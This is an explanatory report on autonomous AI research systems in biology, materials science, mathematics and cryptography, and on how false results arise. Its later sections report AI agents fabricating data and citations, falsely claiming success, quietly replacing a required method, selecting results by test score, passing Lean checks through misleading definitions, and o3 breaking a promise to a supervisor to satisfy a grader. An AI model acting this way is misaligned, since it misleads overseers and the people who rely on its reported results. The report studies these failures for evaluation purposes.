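The largest jump in performance came in the fourth round, after several changes at once. The team gave GPT-5 web access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous best recipe. The team also switched to a different DNA design and improved the lysate, so the results don't show how much each change helped. GPT-5 had suggested some of the recipe's important ingredients, such as ribose, before it had access to the paper, which is decent evidence that it was doing more than copying.

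The recipe may not work as well for other proteins. When the team tried one of its best recipes on 12 others, a sensitive test detected nine, but a standard laboratory method detected only six. All the paper's authors work or used to work for OpenAI or Ginkgo, which paid for the study.

### Eve's yeast experiments

The system at Ginkgo searched for a better recipe, whereas Eve, the robot that King's group originally built for drug discovery, now tests explanations. Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced the updated version of Eve in September 2026. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

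Software generated the hypotheses using logic and statistics, without a language model. It searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns, then linked these patterns to amino acid levels in yeast cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, including one that yeast with less arginine tolerates caffeine better. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then designed the tests. One agent drafted several plans, a second picked the best, and a third converted it into a file the laboratory software could read. Robots grew the yeast for 20 hours, tracked its growth and prepared samples for chemical analysis.

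To test the caffeine hypothesis, the robots grew yeast with and without caffeine and at different levels of arginine. They also tested alanine, another amino acid, to check whether the effect was specific to arginine. Caffeine alone cut growth by 53%. Each added millimole per litre of arginine cut the growth of caffeine-treated yeast by a further 19%, beyond the separate effects of the two substances. Alanine had a smaller effect, so the result supported the hypothesis.

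Only two of the nine hypotheses did this well. A third was partly right. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to the compound spermine, as predicted, but glutamate levels inside the cells did not clearly rise, so something else may have caused the effect. In another test, the system predicted that lysine would harm yeast in very sugary surroundings, but it protected the yeast instead.

The second success is the best example of a closed loop. After a test with formic acid, the software looked for substances in the cells that were associated with better growth. It picked aminoadipate, the highest-ranked substance the laboratory had available, which partly protected the yeast in a new experiment. The evidence is weaker than for caffeine. Formic acid and aminoadipate are each highly toxic to yeast, which complicates the analysis, and the level of aminoadipate inside the cells did not rise as predicted.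 Zitnik and colleagues describe the path from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal", and that description applies here because there was only one follow-up experiment.

Two positive results from nine hypotheses is not necessarily a bad outcome for a system that records its failures and reuses the data. Eve checked its ninth hypothesis against data from an earlier experiment, found that they did not fit, and skipped the new experiment. Other laboratories still need to repeat the positive results.

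*AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) quotes King as saying that people remain essential for setting priorities and interpreting the wider significance. People also prepared stock solutions, moved some plates by hand, copied files between machines that weren't on the same network and reviewed every plan for safety before it ran.

### Were the A-Lab's materials new?

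In both biology projects, the instruments measured something fairly simple, such as brightness or growth. Identifying a new material is harder, as work at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, showed. The original abstract of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published in November 2023, reported that the lab had made 41 "novel compounds" from 58 targets in 17 days. Çubuk, who later co-founded Periodic Labs, co-wrote the paper.

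The targets were compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. For each one, a machine learning model proposed up to five recipes by analogy with published ones. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the product by X-ray diffraction. If the target made up less than half of the product, the software used what it had learned about which powders react with each other to choose new ingredients. For one compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen, it avoided intermediate products that had little tendency to react further, which increased the yield by about 70%.

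The feedback helped, but most of the A-Lab's successes came without it. The lab tried 353 recipes, and about 30% of them worked. By the corrected count, it made 36 of 57 targets, 30 with its first, literature-based recipes and six through the feedback loop.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. Their main objection was that the predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, whereas in real crystals two elements often share the same positions at random. Chemists already knew many of these disordered versions, and Leeman and colleagues thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

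One of them was an oxide of magnesium and nickel. If the two metals had formed the predicted ordered pattern, the X-ray data would have contained an extra peak at about 21 degrees. The peak was missing, and the data matched a well-known mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. Five other products belonged to the same family as Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. X-rays sometimes can't show whether the elements are ordered, because elements such as tin and antimony scatter them almost identically. Leeman and colleagues found very poor fits between model and data for 18 of the 36 products they examined as full successes. They had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs and acknowledged that their own fits were not definitive.

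The A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) replied in *Author Correction* that they had meant "new to the prediction platform", not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They then re-analysed the other 40 claimed successes by hand, confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. Independent reviewers assessed this new analysis. The team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success.

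The correction largely concedes the point about novelty. The A-Lab still showed that robots could, with little help, make dozens of compounds that were new to its recipe software. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly concludes that the record supports automated synthesis but supports claims about the compounds' novelty and identity only as stated in the correction.

Results depend heavily on how success is defined. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that databases listed as stable or nearly so. They counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three compounds clearly met this standard, while ten formed disordered versions. The targets were mostly metallic compounds, which the team tried to make by melting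 the ingredients together, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with the A-Lab's. Choosing targets carefully also helps. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier group that kept to one well-understood chemical family and made 15 of the 16 compounds it attempted.

### What goes wrong in practice

The A-Lab runs through the night but sometimes needs human help. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, describes racks jamming, samples spilling and ingredients running out. When the robots can't recover, the system alerts a graduate student, who logs in from bed, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

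Even very reliable robots will stop fairly often. If a night's work takes 500 movements and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, only about 61% of nights will pass without a fault. Most robots in self-driving laboratories also can't detect their mistakes as they happen, according to *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026), which introduces a camera-based system to help them do so.

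Some problems damage the data without stopping the machines. In Ginkgo's first round, copies of the same mixture gave very different results, partly because some ingredients came out of solution and the dispensers delivered others inaccurately. GPT-5 noted the variation in its notebook, but staff had to test the solutions by hand and change them. The typical variation within a plate fell from over 40% in some early results to 17% after the fixes. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20.

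A unit-conversion error in GPT-5's code left every well on one plate with only glucose and ribose from its list of ingredients, so no protein formed. Smith and colleagues found only two badly flawed designs among the 480 plates, though the validation program had already rejected many others. They asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed to allow for rejections.

A synthesis can fail in ways that a robot cannot fix. In the A-Lab, 11 of the 17 failed targets involved reactions that were too slow, one ingredient evaporated before it could react, and one product turned to glass. Staff reground some failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more targets by the team's count. Leeman and colleagues dispute that either was new.

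A wrong measurement is more dangerous than a jam because the system keeps choosing experiments based on it. Suppose an instrument reports a yield of 85 for a recipe that really gives 68. In the earlier example, b would become 85, and the expected improvement would fall to about 0.2 for B and almost zero for A. The system would concentrate on similar recipes, and a real improvement to 75 would look like a failure. Repeating the best experiments, preferably with a different instrument, is a good way to catch such errors.

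Claims of round-the-clock research are therefore more accurate about the machines than about the science. Sisson reports that the A-Lab gets through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but that doesn't mean it produces reliable findings 100 times as fast. Its robots finished their work in 17 days, and the correction came more than two years later. At Ginkgo, eight people handled supplies and did the manual experiments, and six more helped monitor the laboratory remotely. Confirmed results per hour of staff time would measure progress better than the number of experiments.

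## What have these systems discovered, and how strong is the evidence?

The best-supported discoveries are mathematical proofs checked in Lean. Between September and November 2026, AI systems settled a 90-year-old question about fluids, refuted a central assumption of computer science and, with a mathematician's guidance, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The next best-supported discovery is an attack on a digital signature scheme, whose designers withdrew the scheme the next day. In biology and materials, most findings, such as Eve's caffeine result and the A-Lab's compounds, still depend on experiments in a single laboratory.

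### Two attempts at the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line.

In August 2026, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to seriously attempt a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and left every mathematical choice to the model. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the model generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). It failed to prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line. The previous record, from 2020, was about 42%. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the argument, while Claude and another employee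 formalised it in Lean. A later proof by a different method gave the same bounds.

Alpöge contributed much more to the full proof in November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account at length. The proof descends from an argument by Stepanov that settles a related problem about polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, which is how many times over a function equals zero at a point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, and Alpöge compares looking for one to trying to take the derivative of a whole number.

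Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and guided the work to a realistic one where the same tricks might apply. There, he and Claude looked at chains of theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. Each lift imitates multiplicity, and Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts for a sum of length X. Alpöge describes dozens of similar contributions and says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

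Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the proof needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge's account supports the first claim, but the second is harder to assess. An earlier Claude model failed without a mathematician in August, but nobody has reported giving the November model the same simple request. Either way, the November work was more a collaboration than a run by an autonomous research system.

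The proof itself has the strongest confirmation of any result here. Besides the compilation and kernel checks described earlier, the Lean and Mathlib communities used con-leche and con-ron, two checkers formally proven to never accept a false theorem, assuming standard set theory is sound. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that he wrote con-leche because AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He has never seen an agent try this without being asked to.

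Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, as he reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This rules out a proof that assumes its own conclusion. He ran the checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model helped find the proof. That would be a concern if he were the only one checking, but dozens of other people compiled the same files.

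It is less clear what mathematicians will learn from the proof. Alpöge released Lean code without a conventional paper. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) considers the proof too long and rough for mathematicians to tell yet whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, each involving three of them, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every condition. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ assignments to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no algorithm could do fundamentally better, meaning that for some fixed c greater than zero, every algorithm would need at least 2^(cn) steps.

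OpenAI's model found an algorithm that does better. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time, apart from a much smaller factor, as

2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

As n grows, log log n / √(log n) approaches zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed positive c, which disproves the hypothesis. The algorithm also counts the solutions and works for conditions of any fixed length.

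The improvement grows extremely slowly with the number of variables. If the constant hidden in the O is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the algorithm would take about 2^(0.97n) steps with a million variables, barely better than trying everything. With 2¹⁰⁰ variables, it would still take about 2^(0.66n) steps. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts in his post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs already use. The result matters because it invalidates arguments that relied on the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard, such as finding large groups of mutually connected points in a network.

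Anthropic's model found its own refutation with little help. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and "no human input". Staff then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. This account does not explain how the model came to work on the problem, but researchers had posed it precisely in 1999, so a person would have had little to add beyond the question.

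Both companies have Lean proofs, although OpenAI's covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper. Within days, two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, posted simpler proofs. OpenAI arranged for three leading complexity theorists, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who introduced the hypothesis, to study its proof. Although Lean has checked Anthropic's proof, the site that hosts the paper labels it as mostly AI-written text of which people understand "some parts".

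### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point at which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Since no real fluid can move infinitely fast, the equations would then no longer describe the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000.

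OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents found a singularity. The effort began on September 1, after staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open problems. For Navier–Stokes, they assigned some groups of agents to try to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others to try to disprove it.

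Staff also gave the agents some easier problems, including a similar question about fluids without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them this solution. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with other groups. It also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through.

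The agents reached their proof after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean. They constructed a vortex in a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force. The vortex spirals inward and stretches thin, speeding up as it shrinks while its total energy stays finite.

The force matters because the official problem has several versions, and OpenAI settled the ones that allow a force. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that when most people refer to the problem, they mean the version without a force. The Clay Institute nevertheless said on September 11 that the problem "has apparently been settled". According to Williams, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution in November.

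People therefore supplied the problem, divided up the work and decided where to concentrate the computing, but OpenAI describes no mathematical idea that came from its staff. The agents may still not have worked entirely independently of human mathematicians. Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent about a year on closely related problems, using Claude and Codex, and the rumours turned out to concern their work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

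| Result | Who chose the problem | What people did | Scale of the AI's work | What confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Supplied early ideas and guided the approach | Months of collaboration | Lean, with many independent checkers |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI staff | Split up the agents, shared findings between groups, shifted resources | About 10,000 agents; 130 billion tokens | Lean |
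| Partial result on zeta zeros | An Anthropic employee | Made the initial request; mathematicians later condensed the proof | About 60 agents; 31 million tokens | Lean; a second proof by another method |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (Anthropic) | Unclear | Improved the presentation | 14 million tokens | Lean; a separate refutation by OpenAI |

The amount of computing a system uses is a poor guide to how much it can do on its own. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes used about 9,000 times as many tokens as Anthropic's refutation, yet people intervened in it more often. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes work in the "millions of dollars".

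### Hundreds of results at once

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the internal model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful consumer service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Agents can therefore solve many open problems without the elaborate coordination used for Navier–Stokes.

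Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) highlights several computer science results. One is a way to multiply two n × n matrices in roughly n^2.25 steps, compared with about n³ for the method taught in school. Another is a proof of the unique games conjecture, a long-standing claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Both came with Lean proofs. A third result shows that programs with very little memory gain nothing essential from random choices. OpenAI released that one as an ordinary written proof, so confidence in it depends on how carefully experts check it.

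OpenAI had already chosen the problems, so the release is not evidence that the model can decide what is worth proving. Similarly, people picked the methods that Google's ScientistTwo improved on.

### Breaking a signature scheme

HAWK was a method for signing digital documents, meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing at customer prices.

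Halving the strength of a key is much worse than it sounds, because strength is measured in bits. Going from 128 bits to 64 reduces the steps an attacker needs from about 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Their withdrawal is strong confirmation of the attack, because they understood HAWK better than almost anyone and had good reason to defend it. The attack is also one of the few AI discoveries with an immediate practical use. It kept a weak scheme from becoming a standard, and it exposed no one's data because HAWK had not yet been deployed.

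### From a laboratory signal to a product

Zitnik and colleagues note that several AI systems have produced findings that experiments confirmed. In biology and materials, that is the first stage. Another laboratory then has to get the same result, and someone has to turn it into a product that works outside the laboratory.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins that attach to chosen targets. About 11% of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests. The general-purpose models relied partly on specialised biology models to supply sequences and choose candidates. Success rates also depend heavily on how difficult the targets are, so showing that GPT-6.2 is better than existing design software would require running both on the same targets. Besides binding its target,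 a medicine must reach the right part of the body, have a useful effect there and be safe.

Several suggestions from Google's Co-Scientist have shown promise in laboratory tests. Scientists gave the system a goal, such as finding existing drugs that might treat a type of leukaemia, and chose which of its suggestions to test. Some of the drugs slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. Researchers at Stanford University also found that drugs aimed at targets Co-Scientist had proposed reduced signs of scarring in lab-grown liver tissue.

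In a third case, researchers at Imperial College London had discovered, but not yet published, how certain genetic parasites spread between species of bacteria. When they gave Co-Scientist the question, it ranked their explanation first. Their laboratory evidence supports the answer well, but the answer was not a new discovery. It also required less inference than it first appeared to, because one of the group's earlier papers had already described part of the mechanism.

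People asked FutureHouse's Robin for ways to treat the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, which damages eyesight. Robin proposed looking for drugs that help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. FutureHouse staff tested its first suggestions on cells in a dish, and Robin analysed the data and proposed more drugs. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. The result justifies further investigation of the drug, but tests on cells cannot show whether it would protect a patient's sight.

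Edison Scientific introduced Kosmos in late 2025. A person gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad goal, and it alternates between analysing the data and reading papers for up to 12 hours before writing a report. Independent scientists checked a sample of statements from its reports and judged 79.4% accurate. More than 80% of the statements about data analysis or the literature were accurate, but fewer than 60% of the statements that combined findings into an interpretation were. A report's main conclusion is usually an interpretation of this kind, so the overall figure overstates how reliable Kosmos was on the statements that mattered most. Newer models may well do better.

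None of the funded start-ups is known to have discovered a medicine that regulators have approved or a new material that customers use. This does not show that their approach has failed, since most of these companies are young and a drug normally needs years of trials.

### Progress on the same tests

Individual discoveries are hard to compare because every problem is different. Running the same benchmark on newer models gives a clearer measure of progress. On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests agents on a fixed set of scientific computing tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10% and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 65%. This is a very large change, but the two models come from different companies, so it doesn't measure how fast either company's models are improving. Both models also have successors, so the best current score may be higher.

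People wrote those tasks, however, so even a high score is no evidence that a system can find a question worth studying.

### How many attempts failed?

Companies announce their successes but rarely report how many attempts they made. How much this weakens the evidence for a discovery depends on how the result was checked. A correct proof is correct however many attempts it took. But when failures go unreported, it is hard to tell how reliable a system is and what a typical discovery costs.

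OpenAI has published more about this than most. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the October manuscripts fell into 372 groups of results and that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9%. If each failed attempt used as much computing as the average published result, each solved problem would have required about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro instead of three. The true figure could be higher or lower, since a model may stop quickly on some problems and run for a long time on others.

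Solving 9% of problems that mathematicians had left open is still extraordinary, but a company trying to solve one particular problem should expect to fail most of the time. Similarly, in the September effort, OpenAI's agents used about 170 billion of their roughly 300 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, including the other Millennium problems, which OpenAI set aside.

Companies can also make AI look more capable than it is by announcing whichever famous problems turn out to be easiest. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers this a reasonable doubt about the earlier results but not about the Riemann hypothesis. People had said for decades that solving that problem would be a sign of very advanced AI. This is a good reason to think the target wasn't chosen afterwards, though one success doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

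In laboratory science, unreported failures can make the published findings unreliable. For example, a system might test 100 drugs, of which five work. If the experiment detects four of those and gives a false positive for 5% of the others, there will be about five false hits, and more than half of the hits will be useless. Readers can't work this out if a company publishes only the hits. Repeating the experiment on all nine hits would leave about three real ones and would usually eliminate all the false ones, provided the errors were random and not built into the method.

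## How do false results get into automated studies?

Human researchers also make many of the mistakes found in automated studies, such as leaving a bug in the code or reporting only the best of many runs. An autonomous research system can make them at any stage, and later stages then build on the error. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have language models turn an idea into a machine learning paper, three of which failed. Trehan and Chopra used Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan and evaluate the work, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 to write the code and the papers, all models from 2025.

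Six failures recurred across four attempts at automated research. The models used outdated software they had seen in training, replaced difficult methods with simpler ones, lost track of earlier decisions, declared success too early, lacked the practical knowledge that papers leave out, and designed experiments that couldn't answer the question. Four attempts are too few to show how often these failures happen.

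### Invented data and citations

A language model can write a plausible results section even when it has no results. Yamada and colleagues list inaccurate citations among The AI Scientist's common failures, and its early papers also contained invented details.

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such fabrications get past automated review. The study gave six systems, most of them running on GPT-4o or o3-mini, the research questions and plans of eight award-winning papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The systems produced 45 papers, eight of which were too short to review. Three AI reviewers accepted 10 of the other 37. Three human experts then read each accepted paper, and 59% of their evaluations reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

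That figure counts evaluations, not papers, and an unsupported claim may only be an exaggeration. The experts also knew that AI had written everything, which may have made them more suspicious. But they may have missed some invented results. The CycleResearcher system writes papers without running any experiments, so any experimental results it reported were invented. Experts flagged its papers in only 33% of evaluations, the lowest rate of the four systems with accepted papers. Some of the eight topics called for opinion pieces that needed no experiments, which could explain part of the difference.

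### Code that does not match the method

One of Trehan and Chopra's failed attempts was meant to test a planning method that searches a tree of possible futures. The search and the model of the environment were supposed to learn together. The code completed less than 1% of the training steps in an hour and kept hitting time limits, so the coding agent, Claude Code, replaced the tree search with actor-critic learning, a standard method in which one part of the system picks actions and another scores them. It described the new version as preserving the project's core idea.

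A separate evaluation agent detected that the method's name no longer matched its algorithm. Without that check, a paper could have attributed another algorithm's results to tree search. The experiment was uninformative anyway, because the system had chosen a game so easy that both the new method and the baseline almost never failed.

### Leaked data, convenient tests and the best run

Machine learning researchers usually train a model on one part of their data, use a second part (the validation set) to choose between versions, and keep a third (the test set) for a final score. If test examples leak into the training data, the score partly measures memory. In The AI Scientist's workshop paper, 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. With that much overlap, a network that memorised the shared answers and could solve only 40% of the remaining problems would score 74% (0.57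 + 0.43 × 0.40).

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah looked for this and related problems in two systems, Agent Laboratory and the 2025 version of The AI Scientist. They invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so the models could not have seen the answers before.

Researchers checked whether The AI Scientist and another system had trained on test data by giving 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. Even a perfect classifier should then score only about 80% or 70%. They found no sign that either system had trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist reported a score of 100% in three of its 20 runs. In the runs with impossibly high scores, it had often used only part of the data or generated its own, and its papers sometimes did not mention this.

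Luo and colleagues also had the systems choose four datasets from a list of 20. The AI Scientist made 47% of its selections from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, compared with 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list.

The system also chose arbitrarily between two equally valid ways to calculate accuracy. In all 20 runs where the first one listed in the prompt weighted examples by shape, the system reported only that one, even when the other would have given a better score. This is poor practice, but it is not an attempt to make the results look better.

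The most serious problem was how the systems chose which result to pursue. The researchers took sets of five candidate studies, ranked from best to worst, and reversed only their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results now had the best test score. A system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices as before. The AI Scientist picked the worst candidate in 49% of 200 trials, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory picked it in 10%, up from 1%. When a system uses test scores to choose a result, those scores are no longer a fair estimate of how the method would perform on new data.

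Readers would struggle to notice any of this. Luo and colleagues used a language model as an auditor. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and logs.

### Success declared after failure

In Trehan and Chopra's attempts, the agents that evaluated experiments tended to rely on the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs, so errors left out of the summaries went unnoticed. In one case, the system went on to test its hypothesis even though the standard method used for comparison had performed 95% below its published level, which made the comparison meaningless.

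In *FrontierChallenge*, published in August 2026, Su, Feng and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 97 scientific workflows. In one workflow, the model receives 18 microscope images of a healing wound and must measure how fast the cells close it, then submit the code, tables, plots and a report. The best set-ups fully completed only 20 of the 97.

Ten of the models ran in Claude Code, where 849 of 970 runs failed. The final message contained words claiming completion in three quarters of the failed runs (641) and in 90% of the 121 successful ones (about 109). Such a message was almost worthless as evidence of success, because only about 15% of the runs that ended with one had succeeded, compared with 12% of all runs.

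A run failed if it missed a single requirement, and many failed runs came close to passing. But even among runs that scored less than half of the available points, 61% ended with a claim that the work was complete.

### Proofs that pass through a definition

A proof assistant such as Lean rules out many errors, but an agent can still get a proof accepted by changing what the theorem means. Suppose an agent has to prove that a program always sorts a list correctly. If it defines "sorted" as "the same length as the original list", the proof becomes easy and Lean will accept it, although the program may not sort anything.

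Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise a 2026 study by Paglieri, Cross and colleagues on cheating in research swarms, in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut of this kind. They also describe an audit by Vamshi and Yang that rejected 19 of 44 proofs for a cruder shortcut, a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a statement without proving it.

The placeholder is easy to catch because Lean can list every assumption a proof uses. A misleading definition doesn't appear on that list, so a person or another agent has to read the definitions and compare them with the original question. This is much less work than checking the whole proof, but until it is done, a count of accepted proofs is weak evidence of how many of the original questions were answered.

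### The arithmetic of scale

Even a system that makes none of these mistakes will produce false results if it tests enough ideas. Suppose it tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. Each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and a 5% chance of giving a false positive when there is no effect.

true findings = 50 × 0.80 = 40

false findings = 950 × 0.05 = 47.5

share of findings that are false = 47.5 ÷ 87.5 ≈ 54%

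Testing 100,000 equally promising hypotheses would leave the share of positive findings that are false at 54%, but it would produce 4,750 false findings. In practice the share would probably rise too, because a system that generates more hypotheses is likely to include weaker ones. If only 100 of 10,000 hypotheses were true, 86% of the positive findings would be false.

Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a real search with a similar outcome. Feng, Trinh and colleagues used Google's Gemini to look for solutions to 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it flagged 212 candidates. More than two thirds of the 200 that people graded were wrong. Of the 63 correct ones, only 13 were meaningful, and most of those were rediscoveries.

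Bugs raise the share of findings that are false by hiding real effects. According to *Agon* (2026), which describes another autonomous research system, language models tend to abandon an idea after one negative result, even though first experiments often fail because of a coding error. If such errors hid half of the real effects that the tests would otherwise detect, the 1,000 hypotheses would yield 20 true findings instead of 40. With the same 47.5 false findings, 70% of all findings would be false.

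Reporting only the best run does far more damage. If a method does nothing and each run has a 5% chance of looking successful, the chance that at least one of 20 independent runs looks successful is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A system that did this for all 1,000 hypotheses would report nearly all of the 50 true ones, along with about 609 false ones.

| Procedure for 1,000 hypotheses | True findings | False findings | Share false |
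|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 runs | 50 | 609 | 92% |
| Best of 20 runs, then one test on new data | 40 | 30 | 43% |
| One preregistered test | 40 | 47.5 | 54% |
| One preregistered test, then one replication | 32 | 2.4 | 7% |

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing the results. If the plan specifies one run, it reduces the false-positive rate for a useless method from 64% to 5%. A plan could also allow all 20 runs but require much stronger evidence from each. With a false-positive rate of 0.25% per run, the chance of any false positive in 20 runs is again about 5%. Fujimura had an AI agent save each plan before the experiment that used it. A reviewing model then checked that the plans came first.

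A held-out test lets the system explore freely, then checks its chosen result once on data it has never used. The test doesn't work if the system can see the score and try again, as the two systems in Luo and colleagues' study could.

Replication helps the most in this example. It takes about 88 extra tests and loses eight true findings, but it removes 95% of the false ones if the errors are independent. Rerunning the same code can repeat the same bug, so a number can be reproducible and still wrong. If half of the false findings came from such a bug, about 25 would survive replication, and 44% of the confirmed findings would still be false.

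### Learning what the reviewer rewards

Some false results come from the way developers select or train a system. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure, and it can happen without anything like an intention to cheat. Suppose a system writes many papers and keeps the one with the highest review score. If the papers' true quality and the reviewer's errors both follow bell curves and vary equally, then on average half of that paper's lead in score over an average paper will be reviewer error. Writing more papers increases both the lead and the amount of error in it.

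An automated reviewer also has consistent preferences that a system can learn to satisfy, as ScientistTwo probably did in its second round of revisions. Similar problems affect the choice of ideas. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study, HindSight, which found that the ideas a language model rated as more novel were less likely to match later research. A system that selected ideas by that rating could end up with worse ones.

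Training on a score can have a deeper effect because it changes the model itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that used reinforcement learning to build capabilities and included no safety training.

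They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
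|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

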